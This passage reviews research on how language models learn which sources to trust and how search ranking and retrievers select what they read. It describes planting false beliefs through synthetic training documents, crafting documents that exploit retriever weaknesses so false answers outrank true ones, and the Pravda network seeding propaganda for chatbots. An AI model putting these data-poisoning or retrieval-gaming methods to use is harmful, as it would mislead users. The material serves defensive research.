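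*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains both experiments by proposing that the model forms a hypothesis about how reliable each source is, because that hypothesis accounts for the rest of its training data. This explanation fits the results, but the gradient measurements suggest that the hypothesis may be only a difference in how strongly the model updates.

### Formal style and spelling

Real documents seldom begin with a reliability tag, but a model could use their style in the same way. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. For each person, they wrote two conflicting sets of five biographies, each set in a different style, such as newspaper or novel. After training Llama-2-7B on all the biographies, they gave it pairs of short, plain statements and counted how often it assigned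 a higher probability to the statement that matched the biographies in a given style. A score of 50 per cent means no preference.

| Comparison (score is for the first style) | All five facts | Birth date only |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% | 80.1% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% | 75.5% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% | 77.6% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% |
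| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% | 76.0% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% | 52.9% |

The model favoured the formal styles and good spelling, as many people do. Much of this preference concerned birth dates, and good spelling made no difference for a person's major (48.1 per cent). The score counts a narrow win the same as a clear one, so 60 per cent may reflect many small differences in probability. The model still favoured newspapers over novels (64.8 per cent) when the test statements sounded like a novel, so it was not just matching their style.

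Two Chinese models showed similar preferences on Chinese text, and among Pythia models the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. These results don't necessarily contradict Wan and colleagues' finding that scientific references and a neutral tone did little to make a passage in a model's input more convincing to it. Training changes a model's parameters, while reading a passage in its input does not, so a model can learn more from formal text during training without favouring formal text when it reads two passages side by side.

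Li, Cao and colleagues think that models prefer a style when text in that style usually agrees with the rest of the training data. They first tested this by putting invented newspaper names at the start of biographies. For some of the people described, additional biographies in a neutral style supported one group of newspapers or the other. The researchers then tested the model on different people, about whom the two groups disagreed and no other document took a side. The model had almost no preference when the two groups had received equal support, but it clearly preferred one group's claims when that group had received nine times as many supporting biographies as the other. It even learned to distinguish between volumes of one publication numbered below and above 1,000.

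Using the same method, the researchers removed the preference for newspaper style over novels by giving the two styles equal support, and reversed it by supporting novels nine to one. So further training can change a style preference through agreement with other documents alone. It is less certain whether agreement also created the preference during pretraining, because testing this would require controlled experiments at a scale the researchers couldn't afford.

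All the people in these biographies were fictional, so no version was true. The model learned which newspapers agreed with the majority. Such agreement is a good guide to reliability in a corpus where most documents are accurate and written independently, but ten supporting biographies could also be ten copies of a rumour. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise warn that widespread conspiracy theories could support one another and so make their sources seem reliable.

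### Groups of truthful authors

A model may also have to estimate how reliable a source is on a subject where the source has no track record. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models do this by grouping similar authors. If the BBC and the *New York Times* write in similar ways and hold similar beliefs, the model can treat them as one type, or persona, and predict that a new member of the group will be accurate too. This would be a learned counterpart of what Tseng and Fogg called presumed credibility.

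The researchers first fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chat model, on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 164 unrelated questions from the same test, human judges rated 58.0 per cent of its answers truthful, up from 31.7 per cent before the training. Training on false answers instead reduced the figure to 6.7 per cent, and training on ordinary quiz questions didn't raise it. The true answers can't have taught the model the facts it needed for the new questions, so they must have changed something more general. The change may not have been a truthful persona, because, as the researchers point out, many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and a model can do well by learning to answer "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score by only 5.2 points, well within the margin of error, though training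 on false answers still lowered it a great deal.

A second experiment tested the grouping idea more directly. Joshi and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on equations by seven invented authors, who used four invented operators. Each operator had a right and a wrong meaning, such as addition and subtraction. Three authors used all four operators. The other four used only three of them, and ranged from mostly wrong to mostly right. The researchers then tested how the model would complete equations by these four authors that contained the operator each had not used.

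In one version, two of the first three authors were nearly always right and the third was nearly always wrong. The model predicted that the most accurate of the other four authors would be right about the missing operator and the least accurate would be wrong. In the other version, each of the first three was right about only two operators, with little overlap. The model predicted that even the most accurate of the other four would be wrong, because that author most resembled one who had been wrong about the missing operator.

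A model can therefore extend trust to a new subject if the training data contain a group of authors who are reliable across subjects. The experiment makes this easy by naming the author at the start of every equation. On the web, a good medical journal may publish poor economics, and accurate authors don't agree on everything. The less often authors who are reliable on one subject are also reliable on others, the less a model could learn from such groups.

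### When credible names make no difference

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against the idea that models learn which sources are reliable. The study tested how deeply a model believes a false claim after training on documents that assert it. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A language model wrote 40,000 documents consistent with each claim, in forms such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, one claim at a time. Afterwards, the model often repeated the claim, used it in related tasks and defended it in debate.

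In a test of credibility, a language model revised the documents in four ways while changing as little else as possible. One version attributed the material to well-known, credible people and institutions, and another attributed it to believable invented ones. A third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. The tested model's belief in the claims was about the same for all three.

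The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, which lowered belief somewhat on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that uses highly technical descriptions, so part of it may come from a mismatch between the language used in training and in the test. The rewriting also made many documents more generic. The result is consistent with the preference for formal styles, but it can't show that technical language works as a mark of authority.

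Belief in the claim rose much more when the documents stated it more directly and no longer contradicted the surrounding story. Making the documents look more realistic had a much smaller effect. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a document's apparent credibility matters less than whether it is consistent and direct.

### Random errors and consistent errors

A model might be able to tell from a document's content that its source is unreliable, without knowing who wrote it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, by Konstantin Krestnikov, tests this with mathematical problems that contain nothing to identify their source.

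Krestnikov's figure of 59.0 per cent for correct solutions against equally common random errors, in a model with 86 million parameters, comes from a stricter measure than researchers normally use. Let $p_c$ be the probability that the model gives the correct solution, and $p_1, \dots, p_N$ the probabilities of all the errors the generator could have produced. The correct solution's share is

$$s = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_1 + \dots + p_N}.$$

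A model that only reproduced how often each side appeared would score 50 per cent.

The usual pairwise test compares the correct solution with a single error. A model with no preference for truth might give half its probability to the correct solution and split the other half evenly among ten errors, so that each error gets 5 per cent. The correct solution would then be more probable in every pairwise comparison, with 91 per cent of the pair's combined probability. For the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution had 77.6 per cent of the combined probability when compared with the single error in the training data, and it was the more probable of the two in 87.4 per cent of cases.

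Krestnikov varies the number of false rules that generate the errors and shows how large the distortion can be in a model with 3.5 million parameters.

| Number of false rules | Correct solution wins the pair | Correct solution's share against all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score by 32 points, but the share hardly changed. The first version of the work used this jump as its main argument that training favours correct answers because unpredictable errors are harder to compress. The revised version withdraws that argument. The falling share doesn't show a preference for falsehood either, because very small models give some probability to errors that never appeared in training.

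A pairwise test is fairer when each side contains only one version of the facts. Li, Cao and colleagues gave every person a single set of facts in each style and the same number of biographies for both sets, so their scores don't have this particular problem. *Layer of Truth* (2025), which varies the proportion of false documents in further training, also defines a model's belief as its preference between one true and one false continuation. Such a measure can show which of the two the model prefers, but not whether it would give either answer in its own words.

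The preference for correct solutions disappeared when one false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem. Models of every size up to 86 million parameters then preferred the correct solution in 43.5 to 48.8 per cent of pairs. The figure was below 50 per cent because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to have a higher probability. Models also failed to favour true Wikipedia paragraphs over versions that replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo", preferring the true paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of pairs.

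Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results. The correct solution's share was 54 to 57 per cent against random errors and about 50 per cent against a consistent false rule. In a further test, a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so the model could learn to predict the error. The correct solution's share fell to 43 to 45 per cent. It was still more probable than the specific error in the training data, so the fall may only reflect greater uncertainty in the model's arithmetic.

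In one exception, a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct, and the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct solution 55.6 per cent of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it would be too strong to say that models never filter out a consistent error. Still, training seems to discount a careless source, whose mistakes follow no pattern, more easily than a propagandist whose false claims are consistent.

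### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in whether the model had a chance to learn what a source or style predicts, and whether another document contradicted the claim.

| Experiment | Size of model | How the cue could have gained a reputation | Rival claim in the same training stage | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues, random tags | 2.8 billion | First training stage | No | More use of claims under the reliable tag |
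| Berglund and colleagues, invented outlets | 175 billion | Matching descriptions in the same data | Yes | Better outlet followed in 92 to 100% of cases |
| Li, Cao and colleagues, styles | 7 billion | Pretraining | Yes | Formal versions favoured in 59 to 64% of cases |
| Slocum and colleagues, invented names | 70 billion | None | No | No clear effect |
| Slocum and colleagues, famous names | 70 billion | Pretraining | No | No clear effect |

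The null result for invented names is expected from the other studies. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags had no effect when the tags predicted nothing, and Li, Cao and colleagues' newspapers had no effect when both groups had equal support. The results for famous names do conflict. Khan and colleagues found that models strongly favour some publishers when comparing two articles, so those names do have reputations, but similar names did not affect what Llama 3.3 70B learned.

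Size can't explain this difference, because learned reliability was generally stronger in larger models, and GPT-3, which is larger than Llama 3.3 70B, showed it clearly. However, Slocum and colleagues' model had already been trained to follow instructions, while Pythia and GPT-3 had only been pretrained. Nobody has tested whether this instruction training matters.

The lack of rival claims isn't a sufficient explanation either. In the second stage of the tag experiment, the tags had an effect even though no definitions contradicted each other. Llama-2-7B also learned newspaper and scientific text faster even without conflicting claims. Names might still matter more when there is a rival claim, since a model trained on only one account doesn't have to choose between accounts.

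A source's reputation from pretraining may affect how a model reads but hardly affect how it learns. In a small test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", whose meanings the model already knew. The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" than after "is not", but no better at answering questions about the person's life. If "not" has so little effect on learning, the name of a university may well have none.

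*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge information in their input, suggests that pretraining might teach source comparison poorly because models seldom see several documents on one subject together. This can't be the whole explanation, since the model in the tag experiment learned which tag to trust even though it saw every definition and every question separately. But that model went through the data 20 times and the good tag was always right, whereas evidence about a real institution is scattered and mixed.

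The number of documents is another likely factor. The tag experiment used one short definition per alias, which the model saw ten times in the second stage. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim and found that belief usually appears between 2,000 and 10,000. With so much repetition, a reputable source's name may have added little. Rewriting the documents in everyday language did lower belief with the same number of documents, so belief could still fall, but that revision changed far more of the text than changing the names did. Names may also have appeared too late in many documents to affect how the model processed the claim.

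Finally, the result may depend on how researchers measure belief. In the tag experiment, the gap between tags was larger when the model named the person than when it answered questions about that person. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a much larger difference between measures. They trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. The models trained on false documents gave the false answer in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases when asked directly. In a card game that depended on the same facts, false training raised the share of choices that matched the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 points. For some facts, false training shifted the models' decisions toward the false answer even though they still answered correctly when asked. A direct question could therefore miss an effect of the source, either because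 nearly every answer is already false or because the change appears only in decisions.

### An experiment that could settle it

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train copies of one large model on claims from two groups of invented publishers. In the first stage, other documents would support one group's claims 90 per cent of the time for some copies and 50 per cent for the rest. In the second stage, the copies would train on new claims in documents that were identical except for the publisher's name, which would always come before the claim. Each claim would appear in between one and 10,000 documents, and the other group would contradict half of the claims. Further copies would skip the first stage and see the names of real publishers, some respected and some disreputable, instead of invented ones.

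If heavy repetition hid the effect of famous names, those names should matter when there are a few documents per claim and stop mattering when there are thousands. If a name matters only when the model has to choose between conflicting claims, the effect should appear only for the contradicted claims. If reputations from pretraining affect how a model reads documents but not what it learns from them, real names should make no difference however many documents support each claim, while the invented publishers with a 90 per cent record should still have an advantage. The researchers would need to measure both decisions and direct answers, and compare each correct answer with all the plausible wrong ones.

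This design still couldn't distinguish a source that is right from one that merely agrees with other documents. To do so, it would need to include claims the model can check for itself, such as sums, and most of the other documents would have to support the wrong result. The model could then learn that the outnumbered source is reliable, and its answers about that source's other claims would show whether it had.

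## How links, search ranking and retrievers choose what a model reads

A source's name or record can influence a model only if the source's page reaches the model, and links between pages strongly affect whether it does. The model rarely sees these links. Programs that extract text from web pages often keep a link's words but drop its address, and a page's text doesn't show which other pages link to it. Search engines find those links by crawling the other pages and use them to rank results. A model with a search tool then reads mostly pages that rank well.

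### PageRank

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, developed PageRank with colleagues at Stanford in the late 1990s. It treats a link as a kind of vote. A vote from an important page counts for more, and a page that links to many others splits its vote among them. In a web of $N$ pages, the score of page $p$ is

$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}.$$

The sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. The damping factor $d$ is usually 0.85. A page's score is the share of time that someone clicking at random forever would spend on it. At each step, this person follows a random link on the current page with probability 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a page chosen at random from all pages.

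Take three pages, where A and C link to B, and B links to A. Random jumps give each page $0.15/3 = 0.05$, so

$$\begin{aligned} PR(A) &= 0.05 + 0.85\,PR(B), \\ PR(B) &= 0.05 + 0.85\,[PR(A) + PR(C)], \\ PR(C) &= 0.05. \end{aligned}$$

The solution is about 0.46 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.05 for C. A has only one incoming link, but it comes from B, the most important page, which links only to A. C has no incoming links and gets only its share of the random jumps.

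Page owners can manipulate the score. Suppose C's owner sets up ten new pages that all link to C. The web now has 13 pages, C's score rises to 0.11 and A's falls to 0.36. C's score has gone from about 11 per cent of A's to 30 per cent, although nobody else has endorsed C. Even an honest link isn't always an endorsement. A newspaper that links to a hoax to debunk it raises the hoax's score, unless the newspaper marks the link for search engines to ignore.

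PageRank is one of several methods used in ordinary search. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe an index that matches the words of the query, followed by a ranking stage that combines link analysis with quality criteria.

### Links and votes in training corpora

Links have also helped select pretraining data. OpenAI built the WebText corpus in 2019 to train GPT-2, using pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. It took the score as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or funny, so a joke could get in as easily as a good explanation. About 45 million links yielded some 8 million documents.

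Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive is the raw material for many corpora, uses links to set its crawler's priorities. It scores sites by harmonic centrality, which adds up $1/k$ for every site that can reach the target in $k$ clicks. In the three-page example, B would score 2, because A and C are each one click away. A would score 1.5, because B is one click away and C is two, and C would score 0. A site that few others link to may therefore have few pages in the archive, however accurate they are.

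For GPT-3, OpenAI combined the two approaches. It trained a classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, and kept mainly the Common Crawl pages that resembled the first group. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The classifier used only a page's text, so a page could be kept without any votes if it read like pages that had received them. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a copy of this filter on American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to papers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not match the factual reliability of news sources.

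### What a retriever's score leaves out

A dense retriever scores a page by how closely its embedding matches the question's, and takes no account of links unless its developers add them as a separate signal. The way developers train it explains why accuracy has no place in the score. A typical training example contains a question $q$, a passage $d^+$ that someone marked as relevant, and several passages $d^-$ that nobody did. With $s$ for the score, the loss is

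$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)}}{e^{s(q,d^+)} + \sum_{d^-} e^{s(q,d^-)}}.$$

If the marked passage scores 3 and two others score 1 each, the fraction is about 0.79 and the loss is about 0.24. Training lowers the loss by moving the marked passage's embedding closer to the question's and the other passages' embeddings further away.

Many retrievers are trained on MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries with passages labelled for relevance. For a query about when the *Titanic* sank, a retriever should rank a passage that gives a year above one about the ship's menu. But a passage that gives the wrong year, 1913, is as relevant as one that gives the correct year, 1912, so training would penalise ranking the wrong one highly only if the labels happened to reflect the error.

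### Short texts, early mentions and exact names

A retriever may not score a page much higher for containing an answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) used Wikipedia articles in which they knew which sentence answered a question. For each of 250 questions, they built a pair of documents that differed in one feature and compared the retrievers' scores.

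Retrievers scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than when the rest of the article followed it, and they scored documents higher when the answer came at the beginning rather than later. They also gave higher scores to documents that spelled a name exactly as the question did. For instance, "Esteban Gomez" in a question failed to match "Estevao Gomes" in a document. Repeating the name also raised the score, though less. In most of the retrievers, these features affected scores more consistently than the presence of the answer did. Before it was trained on relevance labels, Contriever scored documents with the answer lower than those without it.

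Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features. One document repeated the name twice and added a sentence that mentioned it but did not answer the question. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and the same four after it. Six dense retrievers ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.4 to 2.4 per cent of cases. Two other designs, ColBERT and the much larger ReasonIR-8B, did so in 7.6 and 8.0 per cent of cases, respectively.

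These figures come from documents designed to make retrievers fail, and few real pages contain one relevant sentence among eight irrelevant ones. On ordinary questions with a collection of 2.7 million passages, the best of the retrievers placed the right passage in its top ten 75 per cent of the time. But spammers can also design documents to exploit these weaknesses. When Fayyaz and colleagues added a false answer to the misleading document, retrievers ranked it above the true one every time. GPT-4o answered 93.6 per cent of questions correctly with the true document, while models given the false one answered less accurately than they did with no document.

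Retrievers tend to rank short texts higher, probably because a retriever compresses a whole passage into a single list of numbers, so unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that the embeddings of longer texts also tend to cluster together, which makes them harder to tell apart. Cutting pages into passages of equal length, as Wan and colleagues did, removes much of the penalty for length, but it doesn't help a page whose spelling or terms differ from the user's.

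A careful medical review may qualify its terms and reach its conclusion on the last page, while a sales page can open with the customer's exact question. That match helps the sales page get retrieved, and Wan and colleagues found that repeating the question also makes a passage more persuasive to a model.

### A preference for machine-written text

Retrievers can also favour a rewritten copy over its original. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts without giving it any of the test questions. They put the originals and copies into one collection and searched it with 300 questions. Human judges checked 50 examples and found the two versions equally relevant every time.

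The table shows how often the top result was a correct passage of each kind. The two rows for retrievers without relevance labels come from a later study, *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026).

| System | Human original on top | AI rewrite on top |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches keywords) | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
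| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| monoT5, re-ranking BM25's results | 19.7% | 39.7% |
| Contriever, without relevance labels | 27.7% | 22.7% |
| E5, without relevance labels | 5.3% | 20.3% |

Both keyword methods, TF-IDF and BM25, favoured the human text here. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, TF-IDF still favoured the human text, but BM25 ranked human and machine text first equally often. The dense retrievers favoured the machine text, as did monoT5, a second-stage model that reorders the initial results.

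Dai, Zhou and colleagues suggested that retrievers process machine-written text more easily because it is more focused and more predictable (lower in perplexity). *Perplexity-Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a causal account in which retrievers learn to treat low perplexity as a sign of relevance. This effect would be a rough counterpart of processing fluency in people, but it would occur before the model reads the text.

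Xion and Nejdl reproduced the original result but disputed the explanation. All four dense retrievers in the first study had been trained on MS MARCO, and preferences varied among retrievers without that training. Contriever favoured human text on both scientific abstracts and Wikipedia passages, while E5 favoured machine text on the abstracts and human text on the Wikipedia passages. Training on MS MARCO shifted Contriever and the other retrievers they tested towards a preference for machine text. Perplexity, measured with the retrievers' own internal representations, predicted relevance hardly better than chance.

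In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 pairings with the collections, significantly so in 61. General-purpose embedding models gave mixed results, and one, BCE, usually favoured human text. The machine-written passages were often shorter, but the preference persisted after the researchers lengthened them.

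Huang and colleagues attribute retrievers' preference for machine-written text to the relevance labels used in training. In MS MARCO, the passages that people marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human-written ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to favour the style of the marked passages will therefore also favour machine-written text, even if its training data contained none.

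This explanation fits Xion and Nejdl's results better than a built-in bias toward predictable text does. Perplexity seems to be a minor part of the style. Across 57.6 million question-document pairs, its correlation with the retrievers' scores was between −0.021 and −0.033, which accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference by choosing unmarked training passages that resembled the marked ones in style, or by removing the embedding component associated with that style.

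A site can copy a newspaper's report, have a model rewrite it and outrank the newspaper. This threatens the reliability of what models read because the rewritten version, even if accurate, would separate the claim from the organisation that checked it.

### What AI search cites

Commercial AI search combines several of these stages, and outsiders can see only the pages it cites. Zhang, Ye and colleagues ran 55,936 queries through six AI search systems and through Google and Bing in the summer of 2025. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 results on an ordinary results page. Of all the domains, 37 per cent appeared only in AI search and 38 per cent appeared in both AI and traditional search. These percentages somewhat overstate the difference, because they compare six AI systems with only two search engines and give a site cited once the same weight as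 Wikipedia.

When AI search and ordinary search shared a site, it was most often the top result of ordinary search, so link-based ranking still seems to influence AI answers. But Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, found that it doesn't determine them, at least not through the user's own query. Of the domains cited in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its results, 53 per cent were missing from Google's top ten for the same query and 27 per cent from its top 100. One likely reason is that AI search splits a question into several narrower ones, and a page that doesn't rank for the original question may rank first for one of those.

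In the largest comparison of one company's systems, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. For example, two lists of nine pages that share three have a similarity of 3/15, or 0.2. The average similarity was 0.18 between Google Search and AI Overviews, 0.16 between Google Search and Gemini, and 0.11 between the two AI systems.

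| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source is one of the 1,000 most popular sites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Any source is one of the 1,000 most popular sites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Similarity of sources when the same query runs twice | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Rated sources of medium or low credibility, questions about politicians | 10.6% | 11.4% | 15.0% |

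Both AI systems were also less likely than Google Search to cite government and educational institutions. The difference in credibility is small for AI Overviews and clearer for Gemini, and the credibility ratings cover only about half the sources. Overlap was also low between two conventional search engines, Google and Bing, which scored 0.14 on a sample of 100 queries, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list. Google Search scored higher than that against either AI system.

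Gemini omits some sources because they block Google's access, not because of how it judges them. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that it never cited, including Reuters, the BBC, the *New York Times* and *Nature*. All of them block the crawler that lets Google use their pages in Gemini's answers. Even a model that has learned to favor Reuters can't select a Reuters page it never receives. Sites that block the crawler also appeared less often among AI Overviews' citations than in ordinary search results, even though the block doesn't apply to AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues call this surprising.

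AI search systems differ a good deal in which sources they cite. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that OpenAI's search model took 27.3 per cent of its citations from encyclopedias and reference works, compared with about 10 per cent for both Google Search and AI Overviews. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited the news agencies Reuters and AP more often than ordinary search did. The median site it cited ranked 713th in popularity, close to Google's 746th, while the median for Copilot was 3,912th and for Gemini 3,805th. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four systems, found that ChatGPT concentrated its citations on the fewest domains. The claim that AI search prefers obscure sites is therefore wrong for ChatGPT, one of the most widely used systems.

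Zhang, Ye and colleagues also looked for features that distinguish sites found only in AI search from those found only in ordinary search. Popularity mattered most, followed by the number of outgoing links. AI search favoured less visited sites that link to more pages. Its pages were also easier to read, with a school grade level of 14.6 compared with 18.2 for ordinary search. These are correlations, and a page with many outgoing links may be a long, well-organised guide that answers many narrow questions.

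An AI answer can cite pages that don't support it. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues asked Google who had won. An AI Overview named Paul and cited several sources, but the only one that reported a win for him was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

### Political leaning and outlets' names

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, compared retrievers and language models on the same news articles. From the news site AllSides, they took 1,340 events of 2024, each with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. A model received a question about the event and both articles, in both orders, and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then calculated

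$$\mathrm{CPI} = \frac{\text{left citations} - \text{right citations}}{\text{left citations} + \text{right citations}} \times 100\%.$$

All five models favoured left-leaning outlets in their citations, by between 4.97 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B) and 10.64 per cent (Qwen2.5-14B), with GPT-4o at 9.15 per cent. The effect is consistent across the models but modest, since even the highest value means that about 55 of every 100 citations went to left-leaning outlets.

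Removing the outlets' names reduced the lean considerably, and swapping the names between articles largely reversed it. Khan and colleagues found that models also relied on names when choosing among AllSides articles. GPT-4o classified outlets as left or right with 99.8 per cent accuracy from their names, but only 63.6 per cent from an article's text alone.

Six retrievers given the same articles showed almost no lean, with values between −2.84 and 1.64, and changing the outlets' names made little difference. Who published an article therefore has little effect on whether a retriever selects it, although it does affect how the model treats the article when writing an answer. A model's preference for reputable outlets can't help an article that the retriever has already left out.

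It is harder to say whether the lean is unjustified. Dai, Cao and colleagues matched the articles by event, and human judges found nearly all the pairs equally relevant, but the researchers didn't match the outlets by reliability. If left-leaning and right-leaning outlets had different records for accuracy, a model that favoured the more accurate ones could show a political lean as a side effect. The researchers also warn against deleting outlet names as a remedy, since a model would then lose its main means of telling reputable journalism from an unverified site. Asking the models to be unbiased usually made the lean stronger.

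### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow, has tried to exploit the way pages are selected. It is separate from the Soviet newspaper of the same name in Hovland and Weiss's experiment. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites write almost nothing themselves and instead republish Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers under many names, so one report can look like dozens.

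In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". The articles could influence a model by being repeated in its pretraining data or by appearing in its search results. Meduza (2025), a Russian news site in exile, quotes the rating company NewsGuard describing an attempt to infiltrate the data that chatbots retrieve.

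In its audit, published in March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as that Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers. This shows that chatbots could be led to repeat propaganda, but the figure is not an estimate of what ordinary users see, because the questions were about claims already known to be false and many were worded to elicit them. The answers also don't show whether the chatbots got the claims from the network itself, because its material appears elsewhere too.

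In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the grooming explanation. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims from Manchester and Bern. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, while 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, so some answers must have mentioned a site without repeating its claim. NewsGuard's question about Truth Social produced no references to the network.

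They attribute the references that did occur mainly to data voids, topics on which reliable outlets have published little or nothing. This is plausible because a retriever ranks whatever its collection contains, so its top ten results can all be bad. If a rumour about a Ukrainian village appears only on Pravda sites, a question about the village will closely match those sites and nothing else.

The study is small and, by its own description, preliminary. It also came after NewsGuard's report, which may have filled some of the gaps. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot. Their answers called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Those fact-checks may not have existed, or may have ranked lower, when the claims were new.

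Data voids and deliberate seeding can occur together. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that both occur, and a propagandist has good reason to publish where nobody else has. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask the same questions with the search tool switched off. A chatbot that still repeated the claim would probably have learned it in training. If it repeated the claim only with search on, they could add one accurate article to the results. If the answer then changed, that would point to a gap in coverage. If it stayed the same, that would suggest that the number of copies mattered, as it did when Schuster and colleagues repeated a table in the input.

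Fact-checkers can fill a gap by publishing early, and a search company can quickly block 150 known domains. Blocking works less well once the material has moved to more trusted sites. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against disinformation, notes that Wikipedia has cited sources in the Pravda network. A claim that arrives through Wikipedia carries the name of a source that both models and search engines favour.

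More recently, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank in Washington, examined citations of state-aligned media in general in AI answers. It attributes these citations to access as well as judgement, since most large Western news organisations have paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media are free to read. FDD also observes that the answers are often more balanced than the pages they cite, so a user who clicks on a citation to check an answer may land on a more partisan page.

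## Training methods for calibrating trust

Ranking and blocking determine which pages reach a model, while training can change how much the model trusts them. The aim would be calibrated trust, where the model's confidence in a source's claims matches how often such claims prove true. Its confidence in a claim should rise with the measured accuracy of the source. It should rise further if a second source independently confirms the claim, but not if the second source copied the first.

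To score this, examiners need claims whose truth they know but the model can't check, each from a source with a known record. The conflicts between equally plausible records in *Whose Facts Win?* would be a good starting point, though the invented sources would each need a record of accuracy. Suppose the model gives claim $i$ a probability $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts, is the average squared error:

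$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. For example, two sources might publish equally often, but one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent.

| Reader | Confidence in the better source | Confidence in the worse source | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches each source's record | 90% | 60% | 0.165 |
| Ignores the names | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
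| Believes everything | 100% | 100% | 0.250 |
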